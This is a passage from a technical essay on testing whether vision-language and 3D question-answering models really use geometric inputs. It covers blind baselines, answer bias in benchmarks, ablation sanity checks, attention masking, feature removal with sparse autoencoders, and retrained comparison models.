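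No model got all four right in more than 0.5% of the groups. GPT4Scene, again the best, got at least one right in 55.5% of the groups, at least two in 14.3%, at least three in 2.5% and all four in 0.5%. Ma and colleagues average these four percentages into a Viewpoint Rotation Score of 18.2%. This score is the same as ordinary accuracy, although they describe it as stricter. A group with three correct answers counts towards three of the four percentages, so the average is the share of all 3,000 questions that the model answered correctly.

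Low accuracy is also enough to explain the near-zero results for all four viewpoints. If GPT4Scene had an independent 18.2% chance of being right on each question, it would get at least one right in 55.2% of groups, at least two in 15.4%, at least three in 2.1% and all four in 0.1%. The actual results are close to this. Accuracy between 6.6% and 18.2% across the five models is a serious failure, but the test doesn't show a separate problem with consistency.

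### Training on questions that text can't answer

Ma and colleagues tried to correct the models' reliance on text by giving more weight in training to answers that a blind model finds surprising. Surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to the correct word. Each word's weight is

w = (surprise of the blind model) / (surprise of the current model without the scene).

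The blind model's surprise is about 0.11 when it gives the correct word a probability of 0.9, and about 3.0 when that probability is 0.05. If the denominator is the same, a word with the lower probability gets about 28 times as much weight in training. The training loss multiplies this weight by the current model's surprise when it has the scene.

| Training (refined match, %) | LEO, SQA3D | LEO, Real-3DQA | Chat-Scene, SQA3D | Chat-Scene, Real-3DQA |
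|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 52.2 | 19.1 | 57.2 | 22.1 |
| Text only | 50.6 | 13.6 | 51.4 | 14.4 |
| Reweighted | 48.2 | 29.3 | 48.9 | 33.9 |

Reweighting raised accuracy by 10.2 and 11.8 points on Real-3DQA but lowered it by 4.0 and 8.3 points on SQA3D. Chat-Scene's answers to 591 SQA3D questions changed from right to wrong. The filter had removed 441 of those questions, and the blind model had answered 413 correctly. Ma and colleagues interpret this as the model no longer relying on shortcuts, and they found that its attention to 3D tokens also increased.

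However, a model could produce the same pattern by learning to avoid typical answers. Reweighting reduces the influence of training questions whose typical answer is correct, and Real-3DQA consists mostly of questions whose typical answer is wrong. In the door example, the model would learn to say "open".

The loss has a related weakness in that training can reduce it by making the current model's predictions without the scene worse, as well as by improving its predictions with the scene. Since the blind model is fixed, the loss for each word is proportional to the current model's surprise with the scene divided by its surprise without the scene. Shuffling the 3D input of the reweighted models would help show whether they had learned to use the scene. If they had, most of their gain on Real-3DQA should disappear.

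### Typical answers in VSI-Bench

Geometry-augmented models often report their results on VSI-Bench, which has 5,130 questions about videos of indoor scenes. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, found that more than half of its counting questions have the answer "2". They argue that an ordinary blind test isn't enough, because it measures only what a model can already answer without visual input, not what it could learn from patterns in the benchmark's questions and answers.

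Their own test divides the benchmark's questions into five parts, trains a text-only model on four and scores it on the fifth, repeating until every part has been scored. On VSI-Bench, this raised the score of the language model Qwen2-7B from 24.7% to 42.7%. Before training, Qwen scored about the same on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions (25.5%) as on MMStar (24.2%), a benchmark whose designers had already filtered out questions that language models could answer blind. The two benchmarks separated only after training, which added 13.6 points on the VSI-Bench multiple-choice questions but 5.4 on MMStar.

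A model can learn these patterns without seeing the test questions. Brown and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B on 10,000 questions generated by applying VSI-Bench's templates to other rooms. Its score rose by 20.4 points with video and 18.8 points without it. A developer who added a geometry channel and trained on similar questions could easily credit the channel with a gain that came mostly from answer statistics.

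They also filtered VSI-Bench, removing 54% of the questions. The fine-tuned model's blind score fell from 44.7% to 32.0% and its score with video fell from 57.1% to 48.7%, so the difference widened from 12.4 points to 16.7. Removing the same share of questions at random left the difference at 12.4 points on average. The drops in score on Real-3DQA would be easier to interpret if each model were similarly compared with its blind version.

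*Beyond 3D VQAs* took a more direct approach and put averages from the benchmark's own answers into the prompt. The largest gain was on estimating the distance between objects, which is scored from 0 to 1 with partial credit for answers close to the true value. LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B rose from 0.14 to 0.61 and the 72B version from 0.23 to 0.57. Both beat VLM-3R, a model trained for 3D reasoning, which scored 0.49.

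The averages came from the test answers, so these scores don't measure what an ordinary model could achieve. Distance improved most, which is odd because the paper describes averages of object and room sizes. Those averages may have helped the models choose a plausible scale. The experiment does at least show that a score of 0.49 on this task is not good evidence that a model has measured anything in the video.

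### Grey images and wrong images

Blanking the scene can also raise accuracy. In *GeoLatent*, Zhu, Bin and colleagues (2026) tested their model on ViewSpatial, a benchmark that asks about directions from the viewpoint of either the camera or a person in the picture. GeoLatent generates latent tokens for positions, directions and the overall geometry of a scene before it answers. A control model had the same training data and schedule but no tokens for overall geometry.

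For the blank condition, Zhu and colleagues replaced each image with a grey one of the same size. For the mismatched condition, they used a different image from the same benchmark and question type, choosing one from another scene whenever the data allowed.

| Accuracy on ViewSpatial (%) | Real image | Grey image | Wrong image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeoLatent, all questions | 43.20 | 27.13 | 32.71 |
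| Control, all questions | 42.44 | 31.95 | 33.38 |
| GeoLatent, Camera questions | 53.20 | 28.67 | 34.16 |
| Control, Camera questions | 49.44 | 23.47 | 31.78 |
| GeoLatent, Person questions | 28.13 | 24.81 | 30.52 |
| Control, Person questions | 31.88 | 44.72 | 35.80 |

On the Person questions, the control's accuracy rose from 31.88% with the image to 44.72% without it. A likely reason is that "front" is the correct answer 57.2% of the time in one of the two types of Person question, which asks which way someone or something is facing. The correct option letters are spread almost evenly, so checking only for a favoured letter would have missed this.

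The control's answers were worse with the real image, so the image must have affected them. They may have been worse because the model worked out directions from the camera's viewpoint, as it had in training, when the question asked for directions from the person's viewpoint.

Zhu and colleagues calculate that the grey image removed 88.3% of GeoLatent's advantage over chance but only 60.1% of the control's, and conclude that GeoLatent depends more on the image. The breakdown by question type gives little support for this. On the Camera questions, where both models do well, the control lost 26.0 points and GeoLatent 24.5. The difference in the totals comes from the Person questions, where the control guessed better without the image. Wrong images also lowered the two models' overall scores by similar amounts, 9.1 points for the control and 10.5 for GeoLatent.

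### A flawed benchmark or an unused input?

One objection to blind baselines is that they reveal a flaw in the benchmark but don't show whether the model can use geometry. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, made this argument about natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. On a standard dataset, a model given only the second sentence was right 70% of the time, compared with 91% for a model given both.

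They then took examples that a simple or partial-input model had already solved and edited the context so that the correct answer changed. The full model was right on at least 75% of the edited examples in seven of the eight kinds of edit, and on 42% in the eighth, so it usually used the context even where it could have ignored it. Elazar and colleagues later tested more models on ten datasets and found that reliance on such shortcuts varied mainly with the data. A strong blind baseline is therefore a reason to test whether the full model uses the context, because the baseline alone can't establish that.

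LEO's results on SQA3D support the objection. The blind-trained version scored only 1.6 points less than the ordinary one, so a model that ignored the scene could have done almost as well. Yet shuffling the 3D input lowered LEO's score by 5.5 points, or about 194 correct answers, too many to be due to chance. LEO must have been using its 3D input, even on some questions it could have learned to answer from the text. This doesn't prove that it used the arrangement of the room, because the 3D input also shows which objects are present. The paper doesn't specify whether the shuffle moved data between rooms or within them.

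Telling a flawed benchmark from an unused input requires comparing several models on the same questions. The May 2026 revision of *The Point, the Vision and the Text* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) includes such a comparison. Its benchmark, ScanReQA, contains questions about spatial relations from ScanQA in both directions. If a lamp is to the left of a bed, for example, one question is about the lamp's position relative to the bed and another is about the bed's position relative to the lamp. Zhang, Peng and colleagues masked the point cloud's coordinates in one condition. In another, they masked its colours, or the image features in models that use them.

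| Accuracy on ScanReQA's relation questions (%) | LEO | LL3DA | 3D-LLM | Chat-Scene | Chat-3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original input | 43.5 | 24.1 | 35.2 | 36.9 | 23.1 |
| Coordinates masked | 25.2 | 4.5 | 34.2 | 35.3 | 23.9 |
| Colours or images masked | 35.9 | 24.3 | 28.5 | 27.0 | 23.4 |
| Everything masked | 21.7 | 7.9 | 27.3 | 28.8 | 23.9 |
| Text description only | 31.5 | 19.3 | 14.1 | 47.3 | 41.4 |

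The answers were still easy to guess, even though the questions were asked in both directions to remove bias. With everything masked, four of the five models scored between 21.7% and 28.8%. Getting all four questions about a relation right was much harder, and the best score was LEO's 11.2%.

LEO is the positive control. Masking the coordinates lowered its score by 18.3 points, or 84% of its advantage over its own blind score, so these questions can reveal dependence on coordinates. On the same questions, 3D-LLM and Chat-Scene lost only 1.0 and 1.6 points without coordinates, but 6.7 and 9.9 points when Zhang and colleagues masked the models' image features. The small losses without coordinates are therefore due to the models and not just to a flaw in the benchmark.

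The results for the other two models are less informative. Chat-3D scored no better with its original input than with everything masked, so it had no gain from the scene to lose when the coordinates were removed. LL3DA fell to 4.5%, far below what most of the models scored without the scene, which suggests that the masking disrupted its answers in general.

Even LEO's drop in score may reflect a failure to recognise objects rather than a loss of spatial reasoning. LEO turns the points of each object into a single token, so masking the coordinates removes the object's shape as well as its place in the room. On ScanQA, where not every question is about a spatial relation, masking lowered LEO's score even more, by 23.4 points.

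Replacing the scene with a text description raised Chat-Scene's score from 36.9% to 47.3% and Chat-3D's from 23.1% to 41.4%. On ScanQA, Chat-Scene rose from 40.3% to 55.5% and Chat-3D from 10.1% to 46.7%. Adding the original inputs back to the text didn't help either model. Zhang and colleagues conclude that point clouds have not proved necessary for the best results on these tasks.

But the text also supplies geometry, since it lists every object's location and size along with its category and appearance, so it is not a blind baseline. The result suggests that both models handle information about a scene better in words than in their own 3D format, but it doesn't show whether the locations, the sizes or just the names of the objects made the difference.

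When their coordinates are masked, 3D-LLM and Chat-Scene still receive features from photographs taken at several viewpoints, and these features also contain information about the room's layout. Both models answer these questions about equally well without explicit coordinates, but they may still be using geometry from the images.

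## Checking that the removal took effect and that no other route supplied the geometry

An ablation can leave accuracy unchanged even when the questions require geometry and the model uses it. The altered values may never have reached the computation that produces the answer, or the model may have obtained the same information by another route. An experimenter can check for both, mostly with extra runs of the same model.

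### How a change gets lost

Some models multiply their geometry features by a learned gate. GeoReader, for example, computes its token as B + g P(Z), where g is between 0 and 1. If g is 0.01 for a question, zeroing P(Z) changes the token by only a hundredth of P(Z), and the answer probably won't change. Zhang and colleagues gave their model GeoSR a gate for each fused token because plain addition lets a model down-weight geometry everywhere.

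If the gate is closed, a null result shows that the model isn't using the geometry on those questions, but not that the later layers couldn't use it. The experimenter should record the gate values and, if they are near zero, repeat the test with the gate held open. Gates can have a large effect on performance. *Understanding the Impact of Geometric Foundation Models on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that a robot policy had success rates of 5–27% when its fused geometry features had neither a gate nor position embeddings. Adding a learned gate raised them to 64–89% on most tasks.

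LLaVA's language model normalises each vector by dividing it by its root mean square, which can also hide a change. Shrinking a geometry vector to a tenth of its length, for example, leaves its query, key and value in the first layer the same. Normalisation can also partly offset a real removal. Suppose one component adds (3, 0) to a token's vector and the rest of the network adds (3, 2), for a sum of (6, 2). Removing that component leaves (3, 2), which halves the first coordinate, but after normalisation the coordinate falls by only 12%, from 1.34 to 1.18. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) confirmed that this rescaling can by itself offset part of the effect of removing an attention head.

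Later layers can compensate more actively. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter language model as it completed factual statements, such as which sport an athlete plays. They replaced one attention layer's output with its output for other prompts, then measured how much each later layer contributed to the score of the word the intact model had favoured. A later attention layer often contributed more than before, and MLP layers that normally lower that word's score lowered it less. For middle layers, these changes restored about 70% of the lost score. The model had been trained without dropout, the random switching off of parts of a network during training, which had earlier been proposed as an explanation for such repair.

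A model can repair an ablation only if it has another source for the information that was removed. In that experiment, the other layers still had access to the prompt. In a positional ablation, the source may be the position encoding, because rotary models apply it again in every layer.

In *How Vision Transformers Represent Position*, Mannes, Maturi and colleagues (2026) switched off rotary encoding in the first six layers of twelve-layer vision transformers with no language model, and left it on in the last six. They also shuffled the patches' contents, so any remaining similarity between neighbouring grid positions had to come from position. By the last layer, the four rotary models had regained 50–71% of this spatial structure. In four models that add position vectors only at the input, removing the position features early caused a lasting loss, because no later layer supplies position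 again.

The regained structure did not bring accuracy back to normal. The table shows how often three of the rotary models classified photographs correctly.

| Rotary encoding (accuracy, %) | naver ViT-B | reg1-gap ViT-B | naver ViT-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| On in all layers | 84.6 | 83.9 | 81.3 |
| Off in the first six layers | 70.5 | 56.3 | 48.7 |
| Off in all layers | 38.8 | 29.5 | 24.0 |

Switching off half the layers produced between 31% and 57% of the full loss. An experimenter who edits the rotary angles in only some layers will therefore underestimate how much the model depends on position.

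### Three checks on the intervention

The easiest check is to run the replacement code with the original values. The output should be identical to the unmodified model's, including the score for every possible next token. Mannes and colleagues required bit-identical results from a mask that changed nothing, and checked that their code ran the expected number of times and read the intended layer.

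The next check measures how far the ablation moves the activations. If h is a token's vector at some layer in the intact model and h′ is the same vector after the ablation, the relative change is

‖h′ − h‖ / ‖h‖.

The experimenter measures how much the edit changes the model's activations at each layer, both for the altered tokens and for the position where the answer begins. If the altered tokens hardly change after the first layer, the edit has been lost in the code, a gate or normalisation. If they change but the answer position doesn't, the model isn't passing the difference on. If both change but the answer stays the same, the edit reached the answer position but was too weak or too irrelevant to affect the answer. To judge whether a change is large or small, the experimenter needs a baseline, such as the change caused by a different image.

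The third check is a positive control. The same code should lower performance on a model or task known to depend on the input. *UniVLR* (2026) describes a candidate for models that reason with latent tokens. Zeroing the model's latent states lowered accuracy from 58.8% to 53.2% on one part of a benchmark of high-resolution images, and repeating the first state lowered it from 78.8% to 73.0% on another part. The second result is more convincing because the model produced the repeated vector itself.

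*What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (2026) found much less dependence in four other latent-reasoning models. For every model and dataset, at least one uninformative replacement kept accuracy within two points. UniVLR's accuracy losses show that this kind of test can detect dependence, but they don't rule out a bug in another study's code.

### Replacing a token or masking it

If the geometry isn't in the values the experimenter replaced, the ablation can pass all three checks without removing it. Schofield and colleagues raise this objection to the Token Replacement Test.

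The Space Tokens model receives 32 video frames and a fixed reasoning text. The text names six of the frames, each followed by placeholder tokens, some for the 3D structure of the scene and some for the boxes around objects. Training makes the final-layer vectors at these positions match the features of a 3D reconstruction model and predict the boxes. The placeholders' input embeddings are the same for every frame and scene, so the model has to compute the geometry in its layers by attending to the frames.

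On VSI-Bench, the intact model scored 68.9%. It scored 68.82% with zeros in place of the placeholder embeddings, 68.55% with plain noise and 68.69% with distribution-matched noise. Schofield and colleagues argue that these results show only that the model is insensitive to the input embeddings. They are right about their own model, because its placeholder embeddings are the same for every scene and so contain no information about any particular scene.

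The problem arises when the embedding doesn't carry the geometry, although they attribute it to models that process several images. The continuous depth tokens that Zhang and colleagues tested in LLaVA are vectors computed for a particular image, so overwriting them removes information. A placeholder with a fixed embedding would make the test uninformative even with a single image.

Schofield and colleagues then used attention masking, which prevents later tokens from attending to chosen tokens without changing the chosen tokens' inputs. Their usual attention code doesn't support such masks, so they switched to a slower version that does.

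| VSI-Bench score (%) | Usual code | Slower code, no mask | Slower code, spatial tokens masked | Change from masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object count | 71.8 | 72.3 | 60.4 | −11.9 |
| Absolute distance | 59.4 | 55.8 | 46.3 | −9.5 |
| Object size | 79.2 | 79.0 | 63.7 | −15.3 |
| Room size | 75.7 | 63.2 | 58.2 | −5.0 |
| Relative distance | 68.2 | 62.0 | 50.8 | −11.2 |
| Relative direction | 77.6 | 71.9 | 60.1 | −11.8 |
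| Route planning | 41.8 | 30.9 | 32.0 | +1.1 |
| Order of appearance | 77.8 | 72.2 | 70.6 | −1.6 |
| Average | 68.9 | 63.4 | 55.3 | −8.1 |

A loss of 8.1 points on more than 5,000 questions is far too large to be chance, so the finished model's answers depend on access to those positions. Schofield and colleagues also conclude that the model needs the spatial information encoded there, but masking alone can't establish that.

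Masking a token removes the extra computation it provides as well as its content. The model can use each placeholder to gather and combine information from the frames, including which objects are present and what they look like. Losing that computation could lower accuracy even if the placeholders held no geometry. Masking also leaves text that introduces a frame's 3D features with nothing after it that the model can read, a situation that did not occur in training.

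The size of the losses is another reason for doubt. The model that Space Tokens was built on scored 67.6% without any spatial tokens. Subtracting the 8.1 points lost under the mask from the finished model's 68.9% leaves 60.8%, so masking lowered the score by much more than the tokens had raised it. The pattern across tasks doesn't match either. Room size improved most with the tokens, gaining 9.5 points, but lost only 5.0 under the mask. Object counting had become slightly worse with the tokens, but lost 11.9. The finished model may have come to send all kinds of visual information through these positions.

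The experiment also failed the identity check. The two versions of the attention code should give the same results apart from rounding, but switching from the usual version to the other lowered the average score by 5.5 points and the room-size score by 12.5 before anything was masked. Schofield and colleagues call this a small reduction that doesn't affect their conclusion, since it applies to both masked and unmasked runs. But the conclusion is unaffected only if masking would lower scores by about as much under the usual code.

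Two controls would make the result easier to interpret. Masking the same number of ordinary words in the reasoning text would measure how much harm masking does in general. Replacing the placeholders' internal states with those from another scene would change the content but keep the computation and the format, much as the S-Mind experiment did. If that swap hurt performance nearly as much as masking, the content of the positions would probably explain the drop.

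Masking can also underestimate how much the model depends on the spatial tokens. If the mask applies only while the model writes its answer, words between the spatial tokens and the answer may already carry their information, and the model can still attend to those words.

Making the model answer from the tokens alone tests their content more directly. *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* (2026) did this with Monet, another latent-reasoning model, using 30 new multiple-choice questions about the same image regions. Monet did worse than guessing from the text. The test is small, and a model that has always had the image may fail without it whatever the tokens contain.

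### Two routes to the same answer

Estimated depth or camera pose adds no information that the pictures lack in principle. A model that loses its depth tokens may therefore still judge distance from overlap, the sizes of familiar objects, or how high objects appear in the image. If it can switch to those cues, removing the depth tokens will lower its performance only slightly, even though it normally uses them.

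Suppose a model has to decide whether a chair or a table is closer to the camera. Its depth tokens add 2 points to the score of the right option and the layout of the picture adds 1, so the right option leads by 3. If only the depth tokens are removed, it still leads by 1, and if only the layout is removed, it leads by 2, so the model answers correctly in both cases. If both are removed, the options are tied and the model guesses.

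Now suppose that 800 of 1,000 two-option questions work like this and the model guesses on the other 200. The expected accuracies are:

| | Layout intact | Layout removed |
|---|---|---|
| Depth intact | 90% | 90% |
| Depth removed | 90% | 50% |

Each removal alone costs nothing, and the two together cost 40 points. All four conditions are needed to calculate the extra joint loss:

accuracy without depth + accuracy without layout − accuracy with both − accuracy with neither

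Here the extra joint loss is 90 + 90 − 90 − 50 = 40 points. A positive value means that each source can partly replace the other. A negative value can mean that the model needs both at once, for instance when depth is useful only if the model can match it to an object. Removing either source would then reduce accuracy to 50%, and removing both would reduce it no further, so the extra joint loss would be −40 points. Calculating the same sum for each question gives a paired standard error.

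The right option's lead is also worth recording. In the example, accuracy stayed the same, but removing the depth tokens cut the lead from 3 points to 1, which shows that the model was using them.

For the joint condition, scrambling the encoder's position encoding is better than removing the whole picture. Removing the picture would also hide which objects are in the room, so a large loss in accuracy would be weak evidence about geometry. A set of non-spatial questions can detect general damage from the scrambling. Three routes, each kept or removed, give eight conditions, and removing all three first saves work. If nothing changes on questions that require geometry, and the intervention has passed its checks, no further runs are necessary. If accuracy falls, restoring one route at a time shows which is enough on its own.

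Mannes and colleagues found redundancy in their rotary models. In each model they identified the attention head that did most to rebuild spatial structure, and removed its rotary encoding in the last six layers. With the early layers intact, this lowered accuracy by only 0.5, 0.4 and 1.2 points in the three models in the earlier table, so the head would have looked almost irrelevant if they had tested it alone. With rotary encoding already off in the first six layers, the same change lowered accuracy by a further 4.3, 5.7 and 7.6 points.

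They also ran the four-condition design on a hybrid model with both added position vectors and rotary encoding. They measured how often a probe could identify a patch's exact position from its vector after four layers.

| Probe accuracy (%) | Rotary encoding on | Rotary encoding off |
|---|---|---|
| Position vectors intact | 85.1 | 88.6 |
| Position vectors removed | 4.1 | 0.8 |

Switching off rotary encoding lowered the model's classification accuracy from 80.5% to 37.4%, even though the position vectors kept position decodable. The vectors therefore did not replace whatever rotary encoding contributes to classification. Results also depend on which layer is measured. Near the last layer, the hybrid's spatial structure was almost normal without the position vectors but had largely disappeared without rotary encoding. To test whether one route can replace another, experimenters should therefore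 compare the model's answers in all four conditions.

A model's own written reasoning can be another route. In *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong* (Zhang, 2026), seven open models answered depth and spatial questions either directly or after writing a few sentences of reasoning. When they answered directly, blocking all text tokens from attending to the image changed 26.6–53.9% of the answers. When each model's reasoning was already in the context, without its concluding sentence, the same intervention changed only 2.1–9.0%. Blocking attention to the last spatial relation in that reasoning changed 10–24%.

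The models still depended on the image, because they had used it to write their reasoning. An experimenter who ablates the geometry only after the reasoning is written is testing what the image adds to that text. It is fairer to remove the geometry first and have the model write its reasoning again.

### Removing features inside the network

Experimenters can also make sure that an ablation reaches the computation by editing the activations directly. They can do this with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Some of these directions, called features, correspond to recognisable properties such as a patch's row or the relation "above". Experimenters remove a feature and check whether the model's answers change.

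Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, did this in LLaVA-More, which combines a CLIP encoder with an 8-billion-parameter language model. They looked for features that had changed direction during multimodal training and were active more often on spatial questions. If v is a feature's direction, scaled to length 1, they replaced each activation y at the text tokens with

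y − (yᵀv)v,

which removes everything along that direction. They tested each feature on sentences from VSR, a benchmark that asks whether a statement about a spatial relation in a picture is true. The controls were general yes-or-no questions and the removal of random features from the same layer.

| Relation | VSR examples | Change on VSR (points) | Change on general questions | Random features removed |
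|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above | 341 | −15.5 | −0.1 | −0.9 |
| Across from | 94 | −12.8 | −0.4 | 0.0 |
| Below | 277 | −11.2 | −0.8 | +1.1 |
| At the right side of | 480 | −10.2 | −0.3 | −1.7 |
| Left of | 210 | −9.1 | −0.4 | −1.0 |
| Beside | 188 | −8.0 | −0.3 | 0.0 |

Naghashyar and colleagues describe the losses as 9–16 points, which leaves out the last row. Their appendix reports losses of 5.9 to 10.9 points for five more features. The losses are good evidence that the features affect answers, but the comparison exaggerates how specific those effects are. The researchers built each test set from the examples that activated the feature most strongly. A random feature is probably almost inactive on those examples, and the spatial feature is probably almost inactive on general questions, so removing either in those cases would probably have little effect.

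Mannes and colleagues' results show how much the choice of random features matters. In their vision transformers, position features were active on 14–31% of tokens, while the typical feature was active on fewer than 0.5%. Removing randomly chosen features lowered accuracy by at most 0.9 points. Removing random features that matched the position features in how often and how strongly they were active lowered it by 1.7 to 5.4 points.

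It is unclear whether Naghashyar and colleagues removed geometry. They edited only text tokens, where a feature for "above" might represent the word in the statement rather than the arrangement in the picture. They discarded features that stopped activating when the question was replaced with a neutral request to describe the objects' positions, so the remaining features don't depend entirely on the word. But removing those features could still have made the statement harder to interpret. They tested only one model.

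Mannes and colleagues separated position from image content more cleanly. In the models with added position vectors, about 20 of an autoencoder's 3,840 features marked bands of rows or columns. Passing unedited activations through the autoencoder lowered one model's accuracy from 81.2% to 79.3%, so they added the reconstruction error back. This restored the unedited model's original results exactly. They then swapped the position features between patches.

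| Classification accuracy (%) | Supervised ViT-B | AugReg ViT-B | SAM ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 81.2 | 78.6 | 81.0 |
| Position features from the same patch of another image | 80.8 | 77.9 | 80.7 |
| Position features from another patch of the same image | 56.0 | 53.7 | 49.3 |
| Position features zeroed | 61.5 | 56.6 | 65.2 |
| Matched random features zeroed | 76.6 | 75.3 | 79.1 |

Both exchanges use values that the model produced. Using values from another image but the correct position lowered scores by at most 0.7 points, while using values from the wrong position lowered them by 25 to 32 points. The models must therefore depend on the positions these features represent. The same design would work for geometry tokens in a language model if an experimenter could find features for particular distances or directions.

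### Why attention weights are not enough

Attention weights alone don't show whether a model uses geometry, though papers often cite high or low attention to geometry tokens as evidence. A head's output is a weighted sum of value vectors, so each token's contribution depends on both its weight and its value vector. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.6 to a geometry token whose value vector is the same in every scene, and 0.02 to another whose value vector depends on the scene. Changing the scene's geometry affects the output only through the second token, although the first has 30 times the weight.

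Small attention weights don't rule out use either. An image token may take in information from a geometry token in an early layer, and the answer may draw on that image token in a later layer without ever attending to the geometry token. Averaging over all heads and layers can also hide large weights in the few heads that use the geometry. The small weights that Li and colleagues measured in 3DThinker agree with their ablations, but would have been weak evidence without them. Attention to 3D tokens increased after Ma and colleagues' reweighted training, but this doesn't show that the model had learned to use the arrangement of the room.

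Mannes and colleagues compared the heads that rebuilt position with the heads that mattered most for position in normal use. They identified the rebuilding heads by switching off each one's rotary encoding and measuring the loss. In all four models, the rebuilding heads attended to nearer patches, although the researchers had reason to expect them to attend further across the image. The researchers acknowledge that their attention statistics don't explain what these heads compute.

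Attention weights are more useful for choosing what to test. An experimenter can mask the connections with the largest weights or flatten a head's weights. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), a study of how language models repair corrupted inputs, flattens a chosen head by giving equal weight to the current token and every earlier one. The head still takes in information from those tokens but can no longer favor some over others. If flattening the heads that attend most to geometry tokens doesn't change the model's answers, their selective attention wasn't necessary for those answers, though other heads may have compensated.

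## Comparing with models trained without geometry or with shuffled geometry

A test-time ablation shows whether a trained model uses geometry, but not whether training with geometry improved its answers. A model trained without geometry might answer just as well, so the experimenter has to train one for comparison.

### Use and gain

Let A₁₁ be the accuracy of a model trained and tested with geometry, A₁₀ the accuracy of the same model after the experimenter removes the geometry at test time, and A₀₀ the accuracy of a model trained and tested without it. The test-time loss, A₁₁ − A₁₀, measures use, and the training gain is A₁₁ − A₀₀. They are related by

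A₁₁ − A₀₀ = (A₁₁ − A₁₀) + (A₁₀ − A₀₀).

The last term is the part of the gain that remains after removing the geometry. It is negative if the model then performs worse than one trained without geometry.

In *Training-Time Optical Priors for Wireless Capsule Endoscopy Classification*, Yang, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to recognise disease in pictures from a camera that the patient swallows. They added two channels to the usual red, green and blue: a map of likely blood, and a map of how the capsule's light fades away from the centre of the frame. AUC, averaged over the types of finding, rose from 0.760 to 0.783. When they zeroed both channels in the trained model, AUC fell only to 0.781, so the model kept almost all of the gain. Like estimated depth, these channels repackage information that the model already receives as pixels, though they are not scene geometry.

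The table compares this classifier with three models from earlier sections: GeoReader, by Li and colleagues, and the two versions of LLaVA with depth tokens. Each cell lists A₀₀, A₁₁ and A₁₀, in that order.

| | Training with the input helped | Training with the input didn't clearly help |
|---|---|---|
| **Test-time removal hurt** | GeoReader, zeroed: 68.6%, 89.2%, 77.2% | LLaVA, discrete depth tokens, noise: 76.7%, 77.7%, 68.8% |
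| **Test-time removal did little** | Capsule classifier, zeroed: 0.760, 0.783, 0.781 | LLaVA, continuous depth tokens, noise: 76.7%, 74.5%, 72.6% |

Some models are hard to place. 3DThinker's answers hardly changed when its latent tokens were zeroed or swapped, so it belongs in the bottom row, but the evidence on its training gain conflicts. Its developers' comparison showed a gain of about nine points. *Internalizing Multi-View Geometry for Spatial Intelligence* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which introduced S-Mind, retrained the 3DThinker method on a different base model and found almost no gain. The retrained model averaged 62.86% over four benchmarks, compared with 62.74% for ordinary fine-tuning.

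### What the comparison model controls for

Adding geometry to a model usually adds parameters and often tokens. Even meaningless values can act as regularisation, making the model less likely to fit quirks of its training data. Any of these effects could improve performance without the model using the geometry. Which of them an experimenter can rule out depends on what the comparison model keeps.

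| Comparison model | Same as in the geometry model | Could still explain a gain |
|---|---|---|
| No geometry branch | Data and training schedule | Extra parameters, tokens or noise |
| Branch kept, no geometry in it | Also parameters and tokens | The regularising effect of varied input |
| Branch kept, geometry shuffled in training | Also the range and variety of the values | Little besides correct geometry and chance |

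Fu and colleagues made the second type of comparison by adding spatial tokens to S-Mind's base model without any geometric supervision, which changed its accuracy by at most 1.24 points. Training those tokens to represent the scene's 3D points and camera poses then raised accuracy on MindCube-Tiny from 74.00% to 81.81%, so the extra tokens alone explain little of the improvement.

In *G³VLA*, Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used meaningless geometry as a control. They started from π0, a pretrained robot policy that turns camera images and an instruction into arm movements, and added modules that encode the cameras' calibration (their optical parameters and poses). On LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, the modules raised the success rate from 84.6% to 87.0%. With random calibration in both training and testing, the rate was 83.8%, so the modules gave no benefit without correct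 geometry.

With random calibration only at test time, the success rate fell 7.8 points to 79.2%. This loss was more than three times the training gain of 2.4 points. A policy that has always received random calibration can learn to work from the images alone, but one that has learned to rely on calibration performs worse when the calibration is wrong.

The main difficulty in interpreting a retrained comparison is that the two models may learn different strategies. For example, a model trained without depth may become better at judging distance from the sizes of familiar objects. If it scores as well as the model trained with depth, then depth wasn't necessary for that score, but the model trained with depth may still rely on it.

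Retraining also adds random variation. Two training runs that differ only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the examples, can produce models with different scores. If the scores from repeated runs have a standard deviation of σ, the difference between two averages of s runs each has a standard deviation of

σ√(2/s).

With one training run per model and σ = 1 point, the standard error of the difference is 1.4 points, so differences of up to about 2.8 points could easily be due to chance. A paired interval over questions doesn't include this variation between training runs, because it treats both models as fixed.

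### Static scenes and moving ones

In *Make Geometry Matter for Spatial Reasoning*, Zhang and colleagues retrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with and without a geometry branch. They tested static scenes on VSI-Bench and moving scenes on DSR-Bench, which has 1,484 questions about videos in which objects and cameras move. "Ordinary fusion" in the table means adding the geometry features to the image features for static scenes, and appending a compact set of geometry tokens for moving scenes.

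| Version (average score, %) | VSI-Bench | DSR-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| No geometry | 49.8 | 64.0 |
| Ordinary fusion | 50.2 | 62.8 |
| No geometry, image masking | 49.6 | 58.1 |
| Ordinary fusion, image masking | 50.0 | 64.7 |
| Gated fusion | 50.9 | 64.9 |
| Gated fusion, image masking (GeoSR) | 51.9 | 66.1 |

Ordinary fusion gained 0.4 points on static scenes and lost 1.2 on moving ones. Zhang and colleagues call this pattern reproducible and use it as evidence that models underuse fused geometry. But the 1.2-point loss, measured on DSR-Bench, amounts to only about 18 questions. Even if the two models differed in correctness on only 10% of the benchmark, the margin of error would be 1.6 points, which is larger than the loss. The paper also reports no repeated training runs. The results show no clear overall benefit from ordinary fusion, but they are weak evidence that it did harm.

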